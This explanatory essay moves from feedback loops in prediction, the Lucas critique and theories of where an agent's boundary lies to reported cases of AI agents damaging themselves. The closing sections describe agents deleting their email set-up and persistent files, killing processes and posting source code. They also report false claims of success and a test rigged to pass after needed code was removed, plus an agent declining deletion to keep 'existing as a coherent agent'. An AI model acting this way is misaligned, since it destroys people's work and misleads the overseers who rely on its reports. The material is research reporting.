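When the shop cuts its stock, demand falls too, and the shop earns half of what it expected. Every cut would have raised profit if demand had stayed the same. The shop ends up with empty shelves and no customers, and its data confirm that it has no reason to stock anything. This is self-damaging optimisation, because the shop loses profit through an effect that its model omits.

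The true profit is (e − ½)q², so how much harm the habit does depends on e:

- **Below 0.5**, any stock loses money. The shop cuts its stock towards zero, which is the best choice. With e = 0.4, it loses 0.1 in the first round and 0.016 in the second, and its losses soon vanish.
- **Between 0.5 and 1**, a full shop is best, but the habit still leads to zero.
- **Above 1**, demand exceeds the present stock, so a shop that starts with any stock keeps adding more until it is full, which is best.

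The habit therefore does its damage when the feedback is moderately strong, and neither weaker nor stronger feedback causes the same problem.

The shop is a simple case of an example in *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021). In that example, retraining converges on the worst possible model whenever ε lies between γ/(2β) and γ/β. In the shop, β and γ are both 1, so this interval runs from 0.5 to 1. Retraining is guaranteed to converge for ε up to γ/β, so the guarantee is no evidence that the resulting model will be any good.

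Perdomo and colleagues proved that every stable model lies within 2Lε/γ of every optimal one, where L limits how fast the loss changes with the data. In the shop, L is 1, so with ε = 0.75 the bound is 1.5. Stock only ranges from 0 to 1, so this bound rules nothing out. The bound is informative only when the feedback is weak or the loss barely depends on the data.

Miller and colleagues compare stable models to an echo chamber, where people are reassured by hearing their own ideas repeated. They propose first estimating how the world reacts, then optimising with that reaction included. The shop could try stocks of 1 and 0.8, observe demands of 0.75 and 0.6, and work out that e is 0.75. Its profit is then 0.25q², which rises with q, so it would fill its shelves.

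This works only if the shop assumes the right form for the reaction. It also has to experiment before its shelves are empty, because with no stock, demand is zero whatever e is. If it waits until then, it stops producing the evidence it needs, like the firm that settled on a low price and never tested the high one.

### A forecast that no data can refute

Social scientists worried about self-defeating forecasts long before machine learning. In 1928, Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible because publishing them could make them false, as Perdomo (2025) recounts in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*. In 1954, Herbert Simon and, separately, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani proved that forecasts can influence events and still be correct, but they gave no efficient way to find such forecasts.

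Perdomo shows that, however outcomes respond to its forecasts, a forecaster that randomises can efficiently learn to be calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often events happen. The forecasts can be calibrated within many groups of people at once, and for yes-or-no events they are also stable.

Perdomo then shows that a perfectly calibrated forecaster can be as inaccurate as possible. Suppose publishing a forecast p makes an event's probability p + 0.01 if p is at most 0.5, and p − 0.01 if p is higher.

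| Forecast | Actual probability | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.01 |
| Half the time 50%, half the time just above | 50% on average | about 0.25 |
| 100% | 99% | 0.01 |

The forecaster in the middle row is calibrated, and no continuous statistical test of its forecasts would find a meaningful error. But it explains none of the variation in outcomes, and no other forecast has a higher squared error. Forecasting 0 or 100 per cent makes the squared error 25 times smaller, because either forecast makes the outcome it predicts almost certain.

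Few real forecasts have this much influence, so the example shows only what calibration fails to rule out. It also shows a problem with aiming for the optimal forecast instead. Forecasts of 0 and 100 per cent have the same squared error, but if the event is a bank run, everyone with money in the bank would strongly prefer 0. When forecasts influence events, a designer has to decide which events are desirable, and can't do so on accuracy alone. Farina and Perdomo consider it an important open question when stable models are also optimal.

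### The Lucas critique

Economists call a related problem the Lucas critique. In the 1960s and early 1970s, many of them believed that governments could accept higher inflation in return for lower unemployment, because the two had moved in opposite directions in the past, a relationship called the Phillips curve. Lucas objected in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that such relationships depend on how people make decisions, which changes when they expect a different policy.

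Suppose output rises 0.5 per cent above normal for every percentage point by which inflation exceeds what people expected. Inflation has varied randomly around 2 per cent, so people expect 2 per cent. In the records, output was 1 per cent above normal in years with 4 per cent inflation. A government that trusts the records might aim for 4 per cent every year. Once people expect 4 per cent, output returns to normal, but inflation remains higher than before.

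Lucas accepted that the economic models of the time made good short-term forecasts. Forecasters kept them accurate by constantly adjusting them. For example, if a model's forecasts were too high several times in a row, they lowered its later forecasts by the average error. But Lucas argued that this success was unrelated to whether a model could predict the effects of a new policy, and that simulations of new policies with these models provided "no useful information". The bank's stable model has a similar weakness, since it matches default rates at the present interest rates but can't be relied on to predict defaults at other interest rates.

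Lucas's critique could also undermine Miller and colleagues' remedy. In Perdomo and colleagues' framework, using the same model twice always produces the same data, so a reaction measured once stays valid. In Lucas's account, however, people respond to what they expect future policy to be. If customers came to believe that the shop would always be full, e might change, and the shop would have to model how its customers form expectations.

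Xu (2026), in *DSGE as a Structured World Model*, tests how this affects neural networks that learn to predict simulated economies, which are built from equations for how households and firms plan ahead. The networks were accurate in familiar conditions, but after rare, severe shocks, their errors rose to as much as about 40 times the usual level. Xu then trained the same kinds of network on simulations that included rare events and different policies. For the more flexible networks, this roughly halved the errors after severe shocks. Errors after a change of policy fell by a factor of 10 to 280 where the new policy took the economy into unfamiliar conditions.

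These gains are probably larger than a real government could expect. The same equations generated both the extra training data and the test, so the extra data were guaranteed to be correct. If the equations misdescribe how people react, a network trained on the extra data could learn the wrong reactions.

Economists disagree about how much the critique matters in practice. According to *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (2026), Jesper Lindé found in 2001 that a standard test for it often misses it in small samples, while Glenn Rudebusch concluded in 2005 that it had only modest importance for models of monetary policy. The paper also describes a later argument by Michael McLeay and Silvana Tenreyro that the measured Phillips curve flattened because central banks changed how they set policy. On this reading, the effect the critique describes is visible in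 the data, even though the earlier tests missed it.

Relationships found in past data may still hold after a small policy change. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) cites an argument by Eric Leeper and Tao Zha that people would take a long time to notice a sufficiently modest change in policy, and would behave much the same until they did. A central bank could then use past data to predict the effects of a slightly higher interest rate for a few months, but not of a permanent change in how it sets rates.

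### Agents that read their own output

A language-model agent can create a feedback loop within a single task, without any retraining. At each step, the program that runs the agent gives the model a context C, which contains its instructions, its goal and a transcript of what has happened so far. The model writes an action a, such as a call to a search tool, and the environment returns an observation o. The program then adds both to the transcript:

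$$C_{t+1}=C_t\oplus(a_t,o_t)$$

The symbol ⊕ means "with the following added", so everything the model outputs becomes part of its input at every later step. The model's parameters stay fixed, but its outputs change its inputs, much as the bank's forecasts change the bank's data.

*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) examines what happens when an action fails. Nearly all agent programs copy the failed call into the transcript word for word, followed by the error message, so that the model can learn from its mistake. Capable models generally do, but small models tend to repeat the failed call because its text is still in the transcript. For example, a model that repeats a failed call 80 per cent of the time will make the same call five times on average before trying something else.

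The isolated model can represent this loop, since an agent's history includes its own actions. The loop also depends on what the agent's builders choose to put in that history. They could record what went wrong and leave out the text of the failed call. That would give a small model less to copy but might remove details that a more capable model would use.

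## Where does the agent end and its environment begin?

A language-model agent's transcript can be treated as part of the agent, because it serves as the agent's memory, or as part of the environment, because the language model receives it as input. The person modelling a system chooses where to draw the boundary, but whether their description captures everything that crosses it depends on how the system works. For example, a delivery robot that sells its battery will stop, whether the battery is modelled as part of the robot or as part of its environment.

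### Four choices behind the word "agent"

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that measuring a system's agency requires first choosing a reference frame, a set of prior commitments about what to count. They start from a common definition of agency with four conditions and argue that each condition depends on such a choice.

- **An agent has a boundary.** The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick. Depending on the activity, the stick may count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings.
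- **It is the source of its own actions.** A bird flaps its wings, whereas a wrecking ball knocks a wall over. To test for this, an observer needs a list of possible causes, and changing the list can make an agent appear or disappear.
- **It has goals.** A broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 °C could be described as wanting 20 °C. Any behaviour at all is optimal for a reward that is always zero.
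- **It adapts.** A policy that always gives the same response to the same input is adaptive if any change in output counts, but fixed if only a change in the rule counts.

Jiang showed that moving the boundary between agent and environment can change quantities as basic as the optimal policy. Abel and colleagues cite Jiang's example of a learning program that processes its observations with a neural network. The agent could be the whole network or only its last few layers, with the earlier layers treated as part of the environment.

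Abel and colleagues describe their argument as philosophical and leave a formal definition and proof to later work. They also call the choice of frame arbitrary, which seems too strong. A car's speed also depends on the frame of reference, since the car moves relative to the road but not relative to its passengers. But once we choose a frame, the speed is a matter of fact, and a car that hits a wall hits it in every frame. Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a good frame for agency. One candidate, which they take from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is the frame that best predicts or explains what the system does.

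### Swapping the two sides

Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025) point out in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* that agent and environment have the same form in the usual loop, since each turns the history so far into probabilities for what it sends next. If we swap the labels "action" and "observation", every agent becomes an environment and vice versa.

The paper applies this symmetry to two measures, both in bits. An agent's empowerment is how much its actions can influence what it later observes, and its plasticity is how much its observations can influence what it later does. Suppose a street lamp has a light sensor that its own light doesn't reach, and passing clouds make each reading dark or bright with equal probability. If the lamp always follows the sensor, one bit per step flows from the sky to the lamp and nothing flows back. That bit is both the lamp's plasticity and the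 sky's empowerment. Abel and colleagues prove that an agent's plasticity always equals its environment's empowerment, because both measure the flow from the environment to the agent.

They also speculate that a system is an agent if and only if both its plasticity and its empowerment are above zero. The lamp fails this test, but a thermostat passes, because the room's temperature affects the thermostat and the thermostat affects the room. By the symmetry, however, the room passes too. To call the thermostat an agent and the room its environment, we need another reason, such as a goal that we attribute only to the thermostat.

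### Cartesian frames

Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, build a mathematical theory around the freedom to draw the boundary in different places. A Cartesian frame consists of a set A of options for the agent, a set E of options for the environment, and a function that gives the resulting world for each pair:

$$A\times E\to W$$

If the sets are finite, a frame is simply a table, with the agent's options as rows and the environment's options as columns.

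Suppose a delivery robot runs two programs. A navigator chooses between a short road over a hill and a long road through a valley, and a power manager chooses between full power and a saving mode. We could treat the navigator as the agent and the power manager as part of its environment:

| Navigator's choice | Full power | Saving mode |
|---|---|---|
| Hill road | Arrives | Stalls on the slope |
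| Valley road | Runs out of charge | Arrives |

Or we could treat the whole robot as the agent, which leaves the environment with only one option:

| Robot's choice | Result |
|---|---|
| Hill road, full power | Arrives |
| Hill road, saving mode | Stalls on the slope |
| Valley road, full power | Runs out of charge |
| Valley road, saving mode | Arrives |

Both frames describe the same four outcomes, and neither is more correct. Swapping the rows and columns of the first table gives a third frame, in which the power manager is the agent and the navigator is part of its environment.

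Different frames give the agent different powers. Garrabrant's *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* defines these powers in terms of a frame's rows. An agent can ensure a result if every outcome in at least one row has that result, and can prevent it if at least one row has no outcome with that result. An agent that can do both controls the result. The whole robot controls whether it arrives, but the navigator can neither ensure nor prevent the robot's arrival.

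Observation is also defined in terms of options. An agent observes a fact if, for any two of its options, it can also choose "the first if the fact is true, otherwise the second". If the navigator can see the power setting before it picks a road, its table gains two rows. The row "hill on full power, valley in saving mode" always gets the robot to its destination, and the reverse never does. The navigator now controls whether the robot arrives, although it still has no influence over the power setting.

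Garrabrant proves that an agent can't observe anything it controls. The whole robot controls its power setting, so in this sense it can't observe that setting. If it could, it would have the option "save power if I am on full power, and use full power if I am saving", which contradicts itself. Moving the power manager inside the boundary therefore turns the power setting from something the agent responds to into something it decides. An agent that predicts its own actions treats the same fact as both something to respond to and something to decide, which helps explain why self-prediction causes so much trouble.

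Cartesian frames drop the isolated model's fixed input and output channels and its assumption that the agent persists. Each entry can be a whole history of the world, including one in which the robot destroys itself on the second day. Garrabrant also considers an environment in which a meteor strikes before the agent is born. Every entry in that column is the same, because the agent's choice makes no difference.

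Frames still assume free choice, however, and do not specify what the agent will or should choose. Someone still has to fill in the table, including the results of options the agent will never take, which was the difficulty in the five-and-ten problem.

The table can also leave out something important. Garrabrant and colleagues connect their theory to the statistician Leonard Savage's question of whether the best choice in a simplified description of the world is still the best in a more detailed one. If the table listed only today's points, selling the robot's battery would be the best choice, but it might not be if the table also recorded whether the robot could work tomorrow. The theory provides a precise way to move from a detailed table to a coarser one, but it doesn't guarantee that the best choice will be the same in both.

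### An exact boundary in the Game of Life

Physics can determine whether an agent's boundary is complete. *The World Is Bigger!*, by Lewandowski and colleagues, considers agents made of the same material as their world. One such world is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are.

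This world is universal, meaning that patterns of cells can carry out any computation, so the grid could in principle contain an agent. It is also local, because each cell's next state depends only on itself and its neighbours. To predict a 10 × 10 patch one step ahead, we need to know only the patch and the 44 cells around it. To predict it two steps ahead, we need a ring two cells wide, which contains 96 cells.

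Lewandowski and colleagues model an embedded agent as an automaton, a machine with a finite number of internal states. Some cells in a grid store its internal state, and others serve as its inputs and outputs. They prove that the agent has an exact boundary if, for some number of steps, its input cells are precisely the cells needed to determine how its internal state develops. Everything outside then behaves like an ordinary environment that the agent only partly observes, and the agent behaves like a policy with a memory. The isolated model describes this agent exactly, even though the grid computes everything the agent does.

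The condition is strict because it fails if anything can change the agent's internal state without passing through an input. For example, if the designers count only the cells on the agent's left as inputs, a moving pattern could approach from the right and change the internal state directly. Heat that reaches a robot's chip could bypass the inputs in the same way.

If the designers count the whole ring as input, the boundary is exact and their model covers everything outside the patch that can affect it, including the collision. But the collision may still destroy the pattern that made the patch an agent. Every finite patch of the grid has a surrounding ring, even a patch of dead cells, so the rules of the Game of Life don't determine which patches should be called agents.

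### Why no agent is big enough

Wherever we draw the boundary, the agent occupies finitely many cells of an infinite grid, so some sequences of inputs and outputs will always be impossible for it.

Lewandowski and colleagues ask what such an agent should do with its limited capacity, and propose that it should keep adapting. To measure this, they define "interactivity":

$$\text{interactivity}=K(\text{future})-K(\text{future}\mid\text{past})$$

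Here K(future) is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the agent's future inputs and outputs. K(future | past) is the length of the shortest program that prints them when given the agent's past inputs and outputs. The numbers below illustrate how the measure works.

| Behaviour | K(future) | K(future \| past) | Interactivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats one action | 20 | 15 | 5 |
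| Acts at random | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Complex, but builds on its past | 1,000 | 300 | 700 |

The highest interactivity an agent can reach provably depends on its capacity. No program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general, so the learning algorithm uses prediction errors instead. It compares a frozen predictor of the agent's behaviour with one that keeps learning. Interactivity is high when the frozen predictor makes large errors and the learning one makes small errors. If learning stops, the two predictors are identical and interactivity is zero, so an agent that seeks interactivity can never stop learning.

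In these experiments, the agent observed only its own actions, which it chose with a neural network. Networks with ReLU, a standard nonlinear unit, couldn't sustain interactivity, and their actions had no predictable pattern. Deep linear networks, which leave out the nonlinear units, sustained it. Their actions formed a slowly changing wave that the learning predictor could follow but the frozen one couldn't. Adding width to these networks helped slightly, and adding depth helped much more.

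These experiments compare learning methods and don't test the account of boundaries, since the agent had no outside world. Lewandowski and colleagues also call it a speculative thesis that interactivity measures adaptability. Interactivity depends only on the agent's inputs and outputs, so redrawing the boundary could change an agent's score without changing anything it physically does.

### Markov blankets

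In the Game of Life, the rules specify which cells are neighbours. For an animal or a robot, some researchers look for the boundary in statistics instead, using what they call a Markov blanket. This is a set of variables b that separates the inside i from the outside o, in the sense that once we know b, learning about one side reveals nothing more about the other:

$$P(i,o\mid b)=P(i\mid b)\,P(o\mid b)$$

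Suppose the weather affects the temperature of a room only through a wall. If we know the temperature of the wall, the outdoor temperature gives us no further information about the room, so the wall is a Markov blanket. If someone opens a window, the wall is no longer a Markov blanket, because outdoor air can change the room's temperature without passing through it.

The idea of a Markov blanket comes from statistical inference. Supporters of the free-energy principle, a theory of living systems associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, use it to define the boundary between an organism and its environment. In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues (2020) object that this conflates two ideas. "Pearl blankets", named after the computer scientist Judea Pearl, are tools for working with a statistical model, while "Friston blankets" are supposed to be real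 boundaries in the world. Bruineberg and colleagues argue that the mathematics of Pearl blankets doesn't establish that Friston blankets exist, and that drawing conclusions about reality requires additional metaphysical premises.

*The empire strikes back* (2021) replies that both kinds of Markov blanket are the same mathematical construct, applied in one case to static inference and in the other to systems that change over time. *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) takes a middle position, in which a blanket may usefully approximate a real boundary without literally being one.

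The room shows why the dispute is hard to settle. If heat has to pass through both the outer and inner surfaces of the wall, either surface could serve as the blanket, so the definition doesn't determine whether the wall belongs to the room. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025), which defends the approach, lists this ambiguity among the main criticisms, along with the modelling decisions needed to find a blanket in real data. Another criticism is that the definition may not apply to systems that exchange matter with their surroundings, as animals do when they eat. As with the ring of cells, someone has to choose the variables and the two sides, though whether those variables separate the sides is then a matter of fact.

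### Optimisation without a boundary

In *The ground of optimization*, Alex Flint avoids the problem by not dividing the system into agent and environment. Flint defines an optimising system as a physical system that tends to move from a wide range of starting configurations to a much smaller set of target configurations, and keeps doing so when disturbed. The range of starting configurations is its "basin of attraction".

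Flint's main example is a team of builders in a sealed chamber with materials, plans, food and power. If someone sneaks in at night and knocks down a wall, the builders rebuild it, and the chamber still ends up containing a house. The definition applies to the builders and the bricks together, so it doesn't require identifying which part does the optimising.

| System | Target | It recovers from | It does not recover from |
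|---|---|---|---|
| Builders and materials | A finished house | Removal of a wall | Destruction of the materials |
| Ball in a valley | Ball at the bottom | A push | Reshaping the ball into a cube |
| Ball in a valley, with a robot that wants it at the bottom | Ball at the bottom | A push or a barrier | Damage to critical code in the robot |
| Satellite in orbit | None | – | – |

By this definition, a ball rolling into a valley is an optimising system. Flint accepts this but considers the ball a weak optimising system, because it can recover from few kinds of disturbance. A satellite doesn't qualify, because a push puts it into a new orbit and it doesn't return to the old one.

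Adding the robot makes the system more robust to obstacles, because the robot can lift the ball over a barrier, but it also makes the system more fragile, because flipping a single bit in the robot's code might disable it or make it carry the ball uphill. Flint observes that systems with a clear division between the optimiser and the thing it optimises often tolerate many changes to the thing but few to the optimiser. A tree, which has no such division, keeps growing after it loses a branch and may sprout again even after someone cuts through its trunk.

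Every basin has an edge, and Flint says that a system "dies" when something pushes it over. The delivery robot does this to itself by selling its battery. Flint's example of a computer program shows how easy it is to misjudge where the edge is. The program finds the square root of 2 by repeatedly improving an estimate. If someone changes the estimate to 3 while the program is running, it returns to 1.414. But with Flint's step size, an estimate of 100 becomes about −3,900 at the next step, and the numbers then grow without limit, even though Flint writes that the first estimate can be any number.

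Flint's definition still needs a boundary around the whole system, since the builders would fail without the food and power in their chamber. It also needs a time limit, because any sealed system eventually runs down. Flint acknowledges both points.

A more serious objection, from a reviewer of the essay, is that Flint describes what mathematicians already call an attractor and leaves out learning. The ball reaches the bottom of its own valley, but an agent can pursue its goal in many different worlds without knowing in advance which one it is in. The reviewer thinks the main difficulty of embedded agency is defining learning without separating the agent from the world, and that Flint's definition doesn't help with this. The objection seems right, because Flint's account can describe what the robot lost when it sold its battery but not how it could have learned to keep the battery.

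In *Beware over-use of the agent model*, Flint considers the agent model a good abstraction but objects to using it as the only one, because then nobody can tell which features belong to the world and which belong to the model. Flint compares this to modelling a refrigerator as an ideal heat pump so successfully that people forget the two differ. A fixed policy, meaning an unchanging rule for choosing actions, is one feature of the model that can be mistaken for a feature of the world. In *Pitfalls of the agent model*, Flint (2021) discusses how designers can go wrong by assuming that an AI system must have one.

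Jalen, a commenter on the earlier essay, suggested combining Flint's idea with Cartesian frames, which draw boundaries but don't describe optimisation. Roughly, an agent would count as an optimiser if it chose a row in which most of the entries were in the target set. Nobody in the discussion worked this out in full.

### What an observer can read into a thermostat

In 1970, Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published a theorem titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". If this were true, anything that controls its environment would contain a model of that environment, and an observer could find the agent by looking for the model. But Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) note in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that the proof covers only regulators that aren't unnecessarily complex. Researchers have also built many simple machines that perform tasks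 with no apparent model inside.

Virgo and colleagues prove a different theorem, that every good regulator can be interpreted as having a model. For example, suppose a thermostat has to keep a room between 19 and 25 °C. The room warms by 1 degree per step when the heater is on and cools by 1 degree when it is off. The thermostat switches the heater off at 23 °C or above and on at 20 °C or below, and it remembers only whether the heater is on.

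To interpret the thermostat, an observer chooses a "regulating set". This is a set of combined states of thermostat and room that all satisfy the goal and that the system never leaves once it is inside. At least two such sets exist here:

| Thermostat's state | Room temperature, smaller set | Room temperature, largest set |
|---|---|---|
| Heater on | 20–22 °C | 19–24 °C |
| Heater off | 21–23 °C | 20–25 °C |

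The observer can read each entry as a belief. With the smaller set, a thermostat whose heater is on "believes" that the room is between 20 and 22 °C. After each sensor reading, the new belief includes every temperature that is still possible, as a careful reasoner's would, though it may also include some that the evidence rules out. The theorem states that an agent is a good regulator exactly when an observer can give it beliefs of this kind that always imply its goal is met.

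The theorem doesn't identify a single correct set of beliefs. According to Virgo and colleagues, the observer chooses which system to treat as the agent and where to draw its boundary, what the agent is trying to do, and how it does it. However, the observer can't attribute just anything. If the thermostat switched the heater on when the room was hot, no regulating set would exist and no such interpretation would be possible.

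Some of these models are trivial. A doorstop holding a door open also has a model under the theorem, but it has only one state and its "belief" never changes, whereas a detective's beliefs change with every clue. Virgo and colleagues therefore reject Conant and Ashby's advice that engineers should always start by building a model. Their proof covers only deterministic systems that move in discrete steps, and they say extending it to random systems isn't straightforward.

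The theorem also covers agents that regulate themselves, such as an animal that keeps its body temperature steady. Under the theorem, the model these agents have is still a model of their environment. This fits the earlier example of the robot that avoids fires without knowing it has a chip.

An agent may also regulate itself well in one environment and badly in another, and the theorem lets us interpret it as having a model only of the environments where it succeeds. Suppose the delivery robot always recharges in time when nobody tries to buy its battery. An observer could interpret it as having an accurate model of a world without battery buyers, but that model is wrong once someone offers to buy the battery.

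## Have AI agents in use damaged themselves by misjudging what they depend on?

Several AI agents have damaged themselves by misjudging what they depend on. In experiments during 2026, language-model agents wiped their own email set-up, posted their own source code and shut themselves down halfway through a task. Few studies measure how often this happens. In the best-documented case, a person pressed for the damaging step and approved it twice, so the agent's misjudgement was only part of the cause. The agents that killed their own process are the clearest examples, because nobody had asked them to do it.

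### Six agents and twenty researchers

*Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes how twenty AI researchers spent two weeks in February 2026 trying to break six agents. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to memory files, scheduled jobs, a command line and messaging services. Four of the agents (Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn) used the model Kimi K2.5, and the other two (Doug and Mira) used Claude Opus 4.6.

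Each agent had its own virtual machine and could edit any file in its workspace, including its own instructions. It had an owner, but other people could also give it tasks through email or the chat service Discord. OpenClaw's security advice warns against giving outsiders this kind of access, so the conditions were riskier than a careful user would allow.

Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that serious failures exist, which requires only one example. They did not try to estimate how often such failures occur.

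### Ash wipes its own email

A researcher named Natalie, who was not Ash's owner, asked Ash to keep a made-up password secret, and Ash agreed. When Ash later revealed that the secret existed, but not what it was, Natalie asked it to delete the email about the secret. Ash's set-up was incomplete and had no tool for deleting emails. Ash suggested partial solutions, but Natalie kept pushing, and Ash raised the possibility of resetting the whole email account from its own machine.

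Natalie asked for the reset. Ash went on looking for alternatives, then offered the reset again as a "nuclear" option. Natalie approved it, Ash asked for confirmation, and Natalie approved it again.

Ash deleted its local email set-up and reported that the reset was complete and the secret gone. But Ash had lost access to its email, while its owner, Chris, could still see the message on the provider's server. Chris had to reinstall the software by hand. The next day, Ash posted a long account of the episode in which it claimed that nuclear options work.

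The reset did nothing to delete the email, and it removed the access that Ash would have needed to try again.

### The frame problem

Shapira and colleagues compare Ash's mistake to the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. Early AI programs reasoned about actions using explicit rules, such as a rule that moving a box changes its position. From that rule alone, a program can't conclude that the box is still the same colour or that the door is still shut. It needs more rules specifying that moving a box doesn't affect colours or doors. With 100 actions and 1,000 facts, there are 100,000 combinations to cover. The program also needs rules for indirect effects, such as that a lamp standing on the box will move with it.

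Ash's mistake resembles forgetting the lamp. According to Shapira and colleagues, Ash didn't recognise that deleting the email application would also stop Ash's owner from using it. But language models don't reason from lists of explicit rules, so the comparison describes the mistake without explaining why Ash made it.

### Ignorance, pressure or permission?

Ash's false report is the best evidence that it misunderstood its situation. It treated the set-up on its own machine as if it were the mailbox. However, Ash also called the reset "nuclear" and asked for confirmation, which suggests it recognised that the step was drastic. It may have understood what it would lose better than it understood where the email was.

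The missing tool contributed, since Ash considered a reset only because it couldn't delete a single message. But Ash still had harmless options. Shapira and colleagues point out that it could have asked Natalie to change the password.

Social pressure seems to have mattered in another case involving Ash. Ash had named six researchers in a public post without their consent. One of them, Alex, complained and rejected every remedy Ash offered. Ash gave in. It removed the researchers' names from its memory files, then agreed to leave the Discord server, although only an administrator could arrange that, and refused to answer other users. When Chris told it to stay, it agreed at once.

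Alex also demanded that Ash delete its main memory file. Ash eventually refused because it would then "cease existing as a coherent agent". A few days later, a researcher changed their display name to "Chris", opened a new private channel with Ash, and asked it to delete all its persistent files, including its memory and tool settings. Ash did so. It had already described what losing its memory would mean, so it seems to have complied because the order appeared to come from its owner, rather than out of ignorance.

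Ash therefore probably went ahead with the email reset because it was under pressure and had permission, and it reported success because it was mistaken about the server. The cases also leave it unclear what an agent treats as itself, since Ash would give up its place on the server but not, under the same pressure, its memory. Gorbachev argues in *Compound Agents Agenda*, a forum post from November 2026, that researchers know far too little about this.

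### Flux mistakes itself for a twin

A researcher asked Ash to contact Flux on Discord and compare notes on their recent projects. Flux saw its own earlier messages in the channel, labelled with its own user ID, and mistook them for messages from a second copy of itself. It concluded that the two were either one agent in two sessions or copies made from the same files. It then began posting its source code in the channel to compare itself with the supposed second copy. Pressure and permission played no part in this.

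Ash correctly diagnosed the problem but did not step in. After about six minutes, Flux worked out its mistake and ended the conversation.

The isolated model assumes that an agent can tell its actions from its percepts, but Flux's actions came back to it as percepts, and it misread where they had come from. A twin was possible, because people can run several copies of an agent from the same files. Ash used the same language model as Flux, so that model could spot the mistake, at least from the outside. The damage was slight, but the case is better evidence of a faulty self-model than the email reset is.

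Ash showed a different weakness when a researcher asked it to watch a file until it stopped changing, and to write the time of its latest check into that same file. Every check changed the file, so the task could never end. Ash started two background programs that would run for ever and said the set-up was complete. When asked what would happen with ten such files, it correctly predicted wasted resources and processes that would be hard to stop, but it left both programs running and offered to build a larger version.

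### Agents that kill their own process

*Quine* (2026) describes a way to run language-model agents as ordinary operating-system processes. It distinguishes two ways such an agent can die: its context can fill up, or its process can stop.

Horstmann, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline*, asked coding agents to write software that tracks fruit flies in videos and analyses how the flies walk. In 2 of 27 trials, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6 killed its own session and ended the trial.

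The accident happened in four steps:

1. The operating system keeps a list of running processes, along with the command that started each one.
2. The command that started Claude Code contained the full task description, which mentioned the name of a script that the agent had to write.
3. The agent later wanted to stop this script, so it told the system to kill every process whose entry contained the script's name.
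4. The agent's own entry contained that name, so the system killed the agent too.

In the session that Horstmann and colleagues reproduce, the agent's command excluded the search tool from the processes to kill, but not the agent itself. The system had already given the agent the script's process number, which the agent could have used to stop the script safely.

This is self-damaging optimisation in a simple form. The agent was trying to finish its task but overlooked an effect of its action that made finishing impossible. Nobody pressured it or approved the step, and it had the tools to do better. Unlike AIXI in the anvil problem, this agent lacked only one fact, which it could have looked up.

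Two failures in 27 trials is about 7 per cent, but with so few trials the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 24 per cent. The rate may also be specific to this way of starting Claude Code.

*ResearchGym* (2026), a test of agents on AI research tasks, describes a similar accident. Claude Code noticed duplicate Python processes, decided to start over and killed every Python process on the machine, including its own. The paper recommends letting agents see and stop only the processes they have started, which would have prevented the accidents in both studies.

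Agents have fewer chances to recover from misjudging what they depend on than from most other mistakes. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) analyses 20,574 real sessions and finds that agents corrected about a fifth of their errors in operating the computer, such as wrong file paths and malformed commands. The paper attributes these corrections to the immediate feedback that such errors often produce, but an agent that has killed its own session can't read that feedback.

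Destructive commands can also leave the agent unharmed. *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) reports that an agent apparently deleted the final cut of a Swedish reality competition. The deletion destroyed the producers' work but nothing the agent needed to run.

### Misjudged time and false success

Agents also waste the time and computing power they have for a task. In four cases, Horstmann and colleagues saw an agent stop its own training run because it had misread how long the run had taken. One agent stated that a run had lasted 458 minutes when it had lasted 11, because it had mistaken the combined working time of about 42 processor cores running at once for elapsed time. In 5 of 42 trials with another agent program, Terminus-2, the command line temporarily froze and the agents wrote large amounts of text reporting that they were stuck, in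 one case for 82 minutes.

Newer models still run out of time. *RepoClean* (2026) gave seven models up to an hour to remove obsolete code from software projects. In about 98 per cent of the 1,201 unsuccessful runs, the agent either submitted unfinished or faulty work or reached the time limit. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol almost always submitted something, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-27B reached the limit more often. A hard task can use up an hour even if the agent plans well, so these figures don't measure how well the models judged their time budgets.

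*Termination Lag* (2026) finds that coding agents often keep working after producing a correct solution. Some of the extra steps are tests, which are reasonable for an agent that doesn't yet know its solution is correct.

False reports of success like Ash's occur in coding too. In one *RepoClean* task, Kimi deleted part of a program that other code still needed, then wrote a test that passed because the part was gone. *Bounded Loops* (2026) describes a study by Chen and colleagues of agents that act in physical or simulated surroundings. Systems that reached their goals about equally often differed by up to 19.7 percentage points in measured success, because some failed to recognise that they had finished and others reported finishing when they hadn't. *Bounded Loops* proposes using a separate check that the agent can't alter to decide whether a task is finished.

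### Retraining the model one runs on

An agent may also change its own model while doing routine maintenance. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published in September 2026, describes a controlled test of this. One copy of a language model worked as a coding agent. Another copy powered an application that translated plain requests into an invented query language and at first got every test query wrong.

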